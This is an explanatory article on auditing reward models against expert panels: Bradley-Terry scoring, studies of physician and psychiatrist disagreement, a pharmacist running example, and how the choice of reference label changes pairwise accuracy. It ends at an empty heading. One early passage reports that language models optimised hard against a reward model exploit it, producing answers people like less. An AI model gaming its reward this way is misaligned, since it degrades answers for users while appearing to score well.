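# Noise ceilings for scoring reward models against disagreeing expert panels

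## What does it mean to score a reward model against a panel of experts?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores AI answers to predict which ones people prefer. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to further train the language model that writes the answers. The reward model is itself trained on crowd labels, which are the preferences of paid annotators without special training in the subject. Those labels are probably good enough for judging a birthday poem, but they are less reassuring for a question about drug interactions. The natural check is to have pharmacists judge the same answers and see how often the model's scores agree with their judgments.

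Pharmacists also disagree with one another. If a model matches an expert on three out of four pairs of answers, the mismatches on the rest could come from the model's errors or from disagreement among the experts, which no model could remove. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach given that disagreement, and a raw agreement score is hard to interpret without it.

### From pairs of answers to scores

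A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors to choose between summaries of Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They then took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to predict the contractors' choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did the same for general instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), with about 40 contractors who each ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

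Some rule has to turn two scores into a prediction about a choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its original purpose, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, recall, was ranking sports teams. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then:

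P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Each option's strength is e raised to the power of its score, and A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Only the gap between the scores matters, because r(A) − r(B) equals the log odds that an annotator prefers A. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 about 90%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so developers can set the zero wherever they like. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

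Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%, so it is largest when the formula gave a high probability to the rejected answer.

The formula can represent disagreement. If six annotators in ten prefer A, the average penalty is lowest at a gap of about 0.4, the log odds of a 60 to 40 split. But the training data seldom show such a split. Sun and colleagues point out that a given answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. One label isn't enough to tell whether a hundred other annotators would have agreed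 with it or split evenly.

Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training, the language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, call reward models critical to RLHF, and they trained their own on 26 million pairs using only the Bradley-Terry objective. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a rule instead, such as whether a program passes its tests. They still use reward models because simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences.

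Errors in a reward model affect the language model trained against it, which learns to exploit whatever scores well. Stiennon and colleagues optimised several summarisers against the same reward model, some more strongly than others. As optimisation increased, annotators liked the summaries better at first, then less, and under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A reward model that favours the wrong medical answers could similarly make a language model's answers worse, and annotators without medical training might not notice.

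### How an audit works

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a reward model ranks answers to medication questions as pharmacists would. The auditor first needs pairs of answers that weren't used to build the model. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer supplied both training and test prompts. Keeping pairs out of the training set is not always enough. Liu and colleagues used a set of human-verified pairs to pick the best version of their model and to find its weak spots for the next round of data collection. A score on those pairs would overstate the model's accuracy, and for their main results they used seven public benchmarks.

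The choice of pairs also affects how hard the test is. In the summarisation project, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model. If an auditor fills the test with near-identical answers, agreement will be low both among the experts and between the experts and the reward model. The test pairs should therefore resemble those the reward model will score in use.

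Next, an expert panel of several pharmacists judges every pair. Each pharmacist works alone from the same written instructions, with the two answers in random order and the model's scores hidden. They work alone because discussion can raise agreement. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other on roughly 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had talked over. Discussion may well have corrected real mistakes, but the 95% no longer measures how often two people independently choose the same answer.

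The auditor also has to decide beforehand how to handle ties. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either person had no preference, so that random choices would agree 50% of the time. This simplifies the arithmetic but probably raises the agreement rate a little, because the excluded pairs are the close ones.

The reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as its choice. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5. This loses no needed information for best-of-N sampling, which picks an answer using only the order of the scores. The size of the lead does matter in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm weighs the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. An audit of choices alone will not detect scores that are in the right order but badly scaled.

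The auditor then scores the model by comparing its choices with a reference label, which might be one expert's choice or the panel majority's. The two can give quite different results. The model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the answer chosen in the reference label.

The same table of judgments also gives inter-expert agreement, the share of pairs on which two randomly chosen experts make the same choice. There are ten ways to choose two experts from a panel of five. If the panel splits four to one on a pair, the two experts agree in six of the ten combinations, so agreement on that pair is 60%. A three to two split gives 40% and a unanimous panel 100%. The panel's overall figure is the average over all pairs.

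### Why 75% means nothing by itself

Whether 75% agreement with a randomly chosen expert is a good score for a reward model depends on how often the experts agree with each other. Suppose any two experts on a panel agree on 95% of response pairs. The model then disagrees with an expert five times as often as another expert does, and a hospital would be right to reject it. Now suppose instead that every response pair splits the profession 75 to 25. Two experts then agree on only 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), and 75% is the highest score any model can get, which it reaches by always picking the more popular answer.

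A recent study of image classifiers has the same structure as an expert audit. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built 1,008 pictures designed to make classifiers disagree and had ten people sort each picture into one of two categories. Seventeen other classifiers matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average. People matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the classifiers' lower agreement.

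Reznik and colleagues also estimated a noise ceiling between 85.9% and 88.1%. The lower figure is how often the majority of the other nine people predicted the tenth person's choice, and the higher figure includes that person's own vote in the majority. Both are above 81.3% because a majority vote averages out some individual quirks and so predicts a person's choice better than another single person does. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another and still have room to improve.

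The idea of a noise ceiling comes from psychometrics and neuroscience. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) traces one common estimator to 1910 work by Charles Spearman and William Brown on noise in mental tests. Neuroscientists apply the idea to models of brain activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines the ceiling as the score the unknown true model would be expected to get, given the noise in the data.

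### Agreement among the first labellers

The early reward-model projects reported modest rates of agreement among their human judges. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. On a subset with many researcher labels, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The gap between those last two rates is about the size of the sampling error, so it may not be real. The researchers had written the instructions and defined the task as producing good summaries by their own judgment, so they were as close to experts as this task allowed, yet they still disagreed with each other on about a quarter of comparisons.

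Those rates change how the model's score looks. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on news articles, a kind of text absent from its training comparisons, it agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). Against a target of 100%, the same score would look weak, not far above chance.

Ouyang and colleagues found much the same with general instructions. The annotators who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening judges does not guarantee that they will agree more. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model generalizes to people it has not learned from. They split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on annotators whose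 labels were in the training set and 69.6% on the group left out. Compared with the 72.6% agreement among annotators, the first figure is about what one more annotator would have scored, and the second is three points lower.

These tests don't show how the same models would have scored against pharmacists. The people in the tests came from the same pool as those who labeled the training data, or a similar one, and a model can closely match that pool's judgments while repeating its mistakes.

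### A running example

An invented example lets us test each method against known true values. Suppose an auditor recruits a handful of pharmacists to judge 100 pairs of answers to medication questions. Across the whole profession, pharmacists split 90 to 10 on 60 of the pairs, which we call clear. They split 60 to 40 on the other 40, which we call contested. The recruits judge independently, so each has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular answer on a clear pair and a 60% chance on a contested pair, whatever the others choose. A small panel can therefore choose the less popular answer by chance, and on contested pairs it often will.

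On real panels, experts can split in any proportion, nobody knows the proportions in advance, and experts who trained at the same school may share the same blind spots.

Suppose we score two hypothetical reward models against this panel. Model A gives the higher score to the answer most experts prefer on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of contested ones. Model B always gives the higher score to the answer preferred by most of a crowd of ordinary annotators. The crowd's majority agrees with the expert majority on all but ten pairs, all of them clear.

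| | Clear pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 60 | 40 |
| Split among experts in general | 90 to 10 | 60 to 40 |
| Model A picks the answer most experts prefer | on 57 | on 24 |
| Model B picks the answer most experts prefer | on 50 | on 40 |

Model A's misses are mostly on questions where pharmacists disagree with each other, while all of Model B's are on questions where nine in ten pharmacists would choose the other answer. One of Model B's misses might involve a fluent, reassuring reply that recommends an outdated dose, which most lay readers like but most pharmacists would reject.

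## How much do experts disagree, and why?

The pharmacists' 90 to 10 and 60 to 40 splits in the running example are made up. An auditor with a real panel has to measure how often the experts disagree, and also needs some idea of why. A second look would probably settle a disagreement between two physicians if one of them had misread an answer, but probably not if they differed over how cautious a chatbot should be.

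### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians judged whether some of the AI answers met written criteria, on matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care. Each judgment was a yes or no. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

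To see where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas scored each judgment 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". They modelled each score as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion, and a residual.

| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

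Differences in strictness between physicians mattered little. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average passes about 7 percentage points fewer cases (the square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07). When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

Because the model has no term for the case itself, the 81.8% residual includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad answers, even those on which every physician agreed. A rough calculation separates the two. If a share p of physicians would pass a case, two of them split with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of one physician's label is half that, p(1 − p). A split rate of 22.5% therefore implies that disagreement contributes about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18. On this estimate, disagreement makes up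 about 60% of the variance in the labels, and strictness accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement.

Most of the disagreement was therefore about particular cases, but Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which ones. The choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. No two of 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how much their physicians disagreed. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each case's full text did no better than chance. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, but this is partly because the researchers measured quality with the same votes.

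Missing information was the most promising explanation for the disagreement. For 711 of the questions, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty was present. Some questions lacked context or were ambiguous, as when a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight. Others were complete, but medicine has no settled answer to them. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing, 13.4% where only the medicine was unsettled, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Compared with cases with no uncertainty, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when information was missing (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) and 1.01 times as high when only the medicine was unsettled (0.82 to 1.25). Unsettled medicine therefore had no detectable effect, though the interval leaves room for a modest one.

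This is encouraging for audit designers, because they can add a child's weight to a question but can't settle an open medical controversy. Still, the uncertainty tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also uses different questions, and physicians may have graded the incomplete ones on criteria that are harder to apply. A better test would add the missing facts to the same questions and have physicians grade the answers again.

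The study's main weakness is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. Such a split could reflect an evenly divided profession or a single dissenter. In the running example, two pharmacists would split on about 11 of the 60 clear pairs and 19 of the 40 contested ones. Nine in ten pharmacists would therefore agree on more than a third of the pairs the two split on.

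No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences between physicians from inconsistency within each of them. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the residual. Their guess is based on an earlier study in which pathologists re-read biopsies showing atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

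### Psychiatrists rating mental health answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that expert disagreement can be principled and lasting. They asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models had written to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each answer. After a 90-minute session to practise with the rating scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

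The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the ratings that reflects differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common rule of thumb. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicide than on answers about ADHD. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD, a small difference but probably not due to chance (p = 0.02).

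Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they held different clinical philosophies. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest marks overall. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Expert C wanted answers to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest marks.

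The researchers doubt that further discussion would produce real agreement. The psychiatrists had already practised together, so confusion about the instructions probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible view of good care. Discussion can also reveal a correct answer only if one exists, and Expert B, who said "There's no blood test for a good response," didn't think one did.

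The strongest evidence for this view concerns boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of AI. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, and Expert A's average was 1.69 points higher than C's. In the interviews, C said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The two experts disagreed on principle, although their ratings look much as they would if C were simply stricter.

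Some of the statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. C gave a 2 on boundaries in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance level, was −0.203 for this factor, but a large gap in average marks can produce a negative value even if the raters don't rank the answers in opposite orders. The paper also takes C's high scores on the two harm factors to mean that C saw more danger, yet it describes 5 as the best mark on every factor, which would mean that C saw less.

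Three psychiatrists are also too few to distinguish schools of thought from personal habits, and each rated every answer only once. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say other panels need to replicate it.

### Can experts explain their own standards?

Interviews are good evidence about why experts disagree only if experts can describe how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, and the researchers adapted a small language model to predict each expert's scores.

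The experts differed in how predictable they were. Before any adaptation, the model matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. When the researchers edited the model using a description of each expert's background, also including the expert's own account of their criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgment is tacit. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the accounts may be partly rationalisation, and the same worry applies to the psychiatrists' interviews. But the model was small and may have made poor use of the extra text. The experiment measured how well a model could imitate each expert, not how often the experts agreed with one another.

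### How much the question matters

Agreement depends heavily on what the experts have to decide. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations without being told which came from an AI model. They agreed 71% of the time, about as often as the contractors in the early reward-model projects. An expert's first assessment of a piece of AI work took 109 minutes on average. Experts could call a tie, so the 71% isn't strictly comparable with agreement on a forced choice.

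Very precise criteria can remove nearly all disagreement. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts check AI-produced reports, spreadsheets and other files from 50 professional tasks. Each criterion stated what the file should contain, such as a particular figure and how far the answer could differ from it. The experts agreed on 99.8% of the checks. But preparing each task, with an average of 71 criteria, took an expert three to eight hours. Whoever writes the criteria also decides in advance what counts as good work.

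Experts who write their own criteria agree much less. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders saw the same business cases and reference solutions, but each wrote their own marking scheme. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other.

The same experts reading the same answers can agree more on one question than on another. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate 60 emotional-support replies from AI systems. Their kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user. For how far it endorsed the user's view, kappa was 0.40, with a wide 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64. An auditor who asks pharmacists which answer is "better" is combining many such questions into one, and the pharmacists may weigh them differently.

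### Four sources of disagreement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offer a useful way to sort out these causes in their 2021 book *Noise*. An expert's rating of an answer is roughly a sum:

rating = quality of the answer + expert's strictness + expert's lasting reaction to this answer + variation on the day

Experts differ in how strict they are, which is called level noise, and in how they react to particular cases, which is called pattern noise. Some pattern noise is stable and would reappear if the expert judged the same answer again. The rest, called occasion noise, comes from passing influences such as fatigue. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, applied these categories to 14 studies of doctors' decisions and found level noise in eight and pattern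 noise in seven.

Suppose k experts, drawn at random from a profession, each rate an answer m times. Write L, S and O for the variances of level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. The panel's average then differs from the average the whole profession would give by an error with variance:

L/k + S/k + O/(km)

Using five experts instead of one, each judging once, cuts all three parts to a fifth. Having the same five judge again halves the occasion noise but leaves the other two parts unchanged. Neither step corrects mistakes that the whole profession shares.

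Stable pattern noise includes both case-specific judgment and differences of principle. The two need different treatment, so the table lists them separately.

| Source of disagreement | More experts | Better instructions | Repeat judgments by the same experts | Is averaging legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and inconsistency (occasion noise) | Reduce it | Prevent some misreadings | Reduce it | Yes |
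| Strictness (level noise) | Reduce it | Help, especially with examples of each mark | No effect | Yes, unless the strictness reflects a principle |
| Case-specific judgment (stable pattern noise) | Reduce individual quirks but not shared errors | Help if facts are missing or criteria are vague | No effect | Yes, if the question has a right answer |
| Settled principle (stable pattern noise, sometimes level noise) | Measure the split more exactly without removing it | Remove it only by imposing one principle | No effect | Only as an openly chosen compromise |

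Experts can differ substantially from their own earlier judgments. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 written cases on two occasions. On 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. Lin and colleagues asked their business experts to rescore some proposals after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by a single point, which might not have changed a choice between two proposals. The percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

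Repeat judgments help identify the source of disagreement, even when they don't reduce it. In the running example, the 60 to 40 split on a contested pair could arise because 60% of pharmacists always prefer the first answer and 40% always prefer the second, or because every pharmacist wavers and would choose the first answer on 60% of occasions. One round of judgments would look the same either way. If the pharmacists judged the pair again without remembering their first choice, they would repeat it every time in the first case and only 52% of the time in the second (0.6² + 0.4²).

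How much strictness matters depends on the form of the judgment. Strictness explained 2.4% of the variance in the physicians' yes-or-no labels, but 27% to 33% in *L2-Bench* (2026), a language-teaching benchmark in which practitioners used rating scales. In a choice between two answers, strictness mostly cancels out, because a harsh marker takes the same amount off both. This gives pairwise audits an advantage over audits that use marks out of five. But an expert's principles can still change the choice. If only one of two answers reminded the user that it came from an AI, Expert C would have had a reason to pick that one, and Expert A might not have.

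For case-specific differences, averaging can help a great deal. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) covers a study in which eight to ten experts rated each transcript of simulated AI counselling. On four of the five scales, the reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26. The 1910 formula of Spearman and Brown predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

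kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine raters, that gives about 0.69 to 0.76. The study's own estimates for averaged ratings were higher, at 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers treat them as descriptive because different experts rated different transcripts. The fifth scale, which covered how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change, had a reliability of 0.03 for a single expert and only 0.30 for averaged ratings. The simulated clients showed little resistance, so the transcripts gave experts little to judge, and adding more experts could not make up for that.

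An average can be highly reliable without being right, and its reliability doesn't show that the experts' differences were errors. If half a profession favours explicit AI disclaimers and half does not, a large panel will produce a very stable average that hides the division.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability in professional judgments. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, he argues, at least one of them must be wrong. He recommends collecting judgments independently and averaging them. This makes good sense for a drug interaction, where a pharmacist who misses the danger has made a mistake. But Sibony also accepts that variability is sometimes desirable, so calling a disagreement noise assumes that the experts ought to agree.

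The computational linguist Barbara Plank makes the opposing case in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). She argues that people can label the same text differently because several readings are plausible, and that discarding the variation loses useful information. Jafari and colleagues extend the argument to experts. A's and C's mean marks for boundaries average about 3, a standard that neither of them holds, and a model trained on such averages would learn a compromise that nobody explicitly chose.

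This objection applies less to a vote between two answers, because with an odd number of experts the winner is always the answer that most of the panel chose. Votes on several pairs can still be inconsistent with one another. Suppose one expert ranks three answers X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can match the majority on at most two of those three pairs.

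There is evidence that apparent differences of interpretation are often errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. When the annotators reviewed their own labels and then each other's, they rejected many, and the number of items with only one remaining label rose sharply. The HealthBench results also support this, since missing information was associated with more disagreement but genuine medical ambiguity was not.

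Other evidence suggests that disagreement contains information worth learning. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for an answer instead of one. When they compared its output with repeated human ratings, the model's scores tended to form several separate clusters more often where people disagreed more. Using the spread of scores to reject uncertain judgments also improved the model's decisions. For ordinary scoring, however, they still average the range into a single number.

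The two positions are compatible if researchers can tell errors from lasting differences. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that separates influences including the difficulty of an item, the habits of an annotator and the circumstances of the day. They also offer a test of whether a task behaves as if it has one right answer for everyone or different answers for different people. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a related method that filters out careless labels but keeps consistent differences between groups of annotators. Such methods probably need more data than a typical expert panel provides, because a panel of five pharmacists may include only one from each school of thought.

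Even with a small panel, an auditor can collect some of the relevant evidence. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they see any answers, to avoid rationalisation after the fact. The auditor can also have each expert judge some pairs twice, and can supply missing facts where a question is incomplete. A disagreement that remains after the repeat judgments and added facts, and that follows from the experts' stated principles, is a poor candidate for averaging. The auditor should consider how common such disagreements are when choosing the reference label.

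## Which expert judgment should pairwise accuracy be measured against?

Suppose three pharmacists judge a pair of answers and two of them prefer the first, but the reward model prefers the second. The model is wrong if it is scored against the panel's majority, but right a third of the time if it is scored against each pharmacist separately. When a panel often disagrees, the choice of reference label can move a model's score by more than ten points and change which of two models scores higher.

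Whichever label the auditor picks, pairwise accuracy is still the share of labelled pairs on which the model scores the label's preferred answer higher.

### Four labels, four scores

An auditor can score the model against each expert separately and average the results, or score it once against the answer most of the panel chose. The auditor can also use a verdict the experts reached by discussion, or keep only the pairs on which every expert agreed.

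Take Model A and a single, randomly chosen pharmacist. On 57 of the 60 clear pairs, Model A picks the more popular answer, and the pharmacist picks it too with probability 0.9. On the other three, the two match only if the pharmacist also picks the less popular answer, which has probability 0.1. The same reasoning applies to the contested pairs:

- Clear: 57 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 51.6 matches
- Contested: 24 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.4 = 20.8 matches

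Model A therefore scores 72.4%. If every expert judges every pair, averaging the model's accuracy against each expert gives the same expected figure, with less random error than using one expert.

To score Model A against the majority of three pharmacists, the auditor needs the probability that at least two of them choose the more popular answer. This probability is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 on a clear pair and 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 on a contested pair. Using these values instead of 0.9 and 0.6, the auditor expects Model A to match the majority on 55.5 clear pairs and 21.2 contested ones, or 76.7%. If the label is the majority of all pharmacists, Model A matches on 57 clear pairs and 24 contested ones, or 81.0%.

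Keeping only unanimous pairs raises the score further, because most of the pairs removed are contested, and Model A is weak on those. Three pharmacists all agree on 73% of clear pairs and 28% of contested ones, which leaves about 55 pairs, 44 of them clear. Model A matches the panel on 47.8 of the 55, or 86.8%.

| Reference label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One expert at a time, averaged | 72.4% | 70.0% |
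| Majority of three experts | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Majority of all experts | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| Only pairs on which three experts agree | 86.8% | 82.0% |

Model A scores higher than Model B on three of the labels and much lower on the other, because the labels weight the same error differently. Against a single expert, picking the less popular answer reduces the expected number of matches by 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) on a clear pair but by only 0.2 on a contested one. Model A therefore loses 5.6 matches from its three clear errors and 16 contested ones, while Model B loses 8 from its ten clear errors. Against the majority of all experts, every error loses one match, so Model A loses 19 and Model B loses 10. On the majority label from a panel of seven, Model A still leads by about 0.2 points, but with a panel of nine, Model B leads by about 0.5. An auditor could therefore reverse the result by recruiting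 two more pharmacists.

Real scores change in the same way. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied AI judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to evaluate answers. On 36 comparisons between two chatbots, GPT-4 matched the human majority 69% of the time but a single person's label only 56% of the time. Rankings can change too. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) scored six AI judges against three references: five annotators taken separately, those five plus a sixth whom the study had set aside for disagreeing with the rest, and a majority label. Where judge and annotator both picked a side, the same judge ranked first against all three references, but the middle-ranked judges changed places.

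The effect of using a consensus reached through discussion is harder to work out, because it depends on what happens in the discussion. In *EditScore* (2025), a project on reward models for image editing, pairs of annotators talked through their rankings of edited images. The results are encouraging, as a single pair's rankings matched the majority vote of the full expert pool more than 97% of the time. But experts can also agree because they defer to one another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes news summaries that experts rated in two rounds. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when the experts could see their peers' scores. Some of them may have corrected slips and others may have followed the group, and alpha would rise in either case. An auditor who wants a consensus label should therefore collect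 independent judgments first and keep them.

### Is there a right answer, and are all errors equally bad?

Researchers who study how to score classifiers against human raters have proposed choosing between individual and majority labels by asking whether each case has a right answer regardless of what the raters think, and whether an error on an obvious case is worse than an error on a borderline one.

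| Is there an objectively right answer? | Are errors on obvious cases worse? | What to score against |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either way | Each expert separately, then average |
| Yes | Yes | Each expert separately, then average |
| Yes, and the auditor can find it out | No | The right answer |
| Yes, but the auditor can't find it out | No | No justified best practice |

When there is no right answer, a model's choice is good to the extent that people agree with it. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the first of two letters, and the model picks it. Scoring against randomly chosen readers gives the model 60% credit on average, while scoring against the majority vote of a very large panel gives it 100% and ignores the readers who disagree. Agreement with one randomly chosen reader is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share of people who agree with the model. Agreement with a majority label is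 biased because the vote overstates support for the more popular answer.

When there is a right answer but obvious errors are worse, individual scoring still works, because it penalizes an error on a 90 to 10 pair four times as much as one on a 60 to 40 pair. That exact ratio may not match the real harm, but the errors that more experts would notice at least get the heavier penalty.

The difficult case is when a right answer exists but the auditor can't look it up, and all errors are equally bad. Scoring against individual raters then understates a good model's accuracy. Suppose raters get 80% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones right, and half the cases are positive. A classifier that is right 99% of the time would agree with a single rater only 74% of the time, and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time. A larger panel gets closer to the truth here, so it seems the natural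 choice.

But a larger panel does not always rank two classifiers correctly. The same researchers constructed an example in which one classifier is right on 74% of cases and another on 64%. The better classifier scores slightly higher against a single rater (61.5% to 61.4%) but slightly lower against a majority of three (63.1% to 63.3%). The researchers acknowledge that such gaps are small. In the running example, the error comes from individual scoring instead, and it is larger. If the popular answer is right on all 100 pairs, Model B is right on 90 and Model A on 81, yet individual scoring puts Model A ahead by 2.4 points. A majority of nine would rank them correctly, but an auditor can't know that without knowing how the whole profession splits. Enlarging the panel also doesn't help if most of the profession is wrong.

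The framework also treats raters as interchangeable draws from one population. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study were not interchangeable, since one wanted an explicit AI disclaimer and another did not. A model could agree with one expert 85% of the time and another 60%, and the average would hide the gap. Publishing each expert's score beside the average takes no extra work and shows the gap.

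### A medical pair and a writing pair

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. One answer says yes, and the other warns about bleeding. The auditor can check which answer is right in a drug reference, without taking a vote. A pharmacist who picked the first answer made a mistake, which shouldn't count as a legitimate point of view.

Suppose a question is about a rare combination of drugs that the references do not cover, and the panel splits three to two. The combination is either dangerous or not, but the auditor can't check which. Missing a danger hurts the patient just as badly when two of the five pharmacists missed it too. No best practice is justified in this case. It is probably sensible to report both the individual average and the majority score, and to treat any ranking that differs between them as unsettled. A hospital might still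 reasonably decide that obvious errors are worse, perhaps because they show that a model lacks basic knowledge. That would be a reason to prefer individual scoring, and the hospital should give it before seeing the scores.

Comparing two condolence letters is simpler. Neither is objectively right, so the auditor should score the model against one reader at a time and average the scores. Deciding whose judgment to collect is harder. If the letters are for ordinary people, a panel of professional writers may be the wrong population, and no method of combining their votes would fix that.

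Many pairs in a medical audit involve both safety and writing quality. Two answers may give the same correct dose while one is warmer and the other shorter. Asking separately which answer is safer and which is better written lets the auditor use a suitable label for each question.

### Ties and even-sized panels

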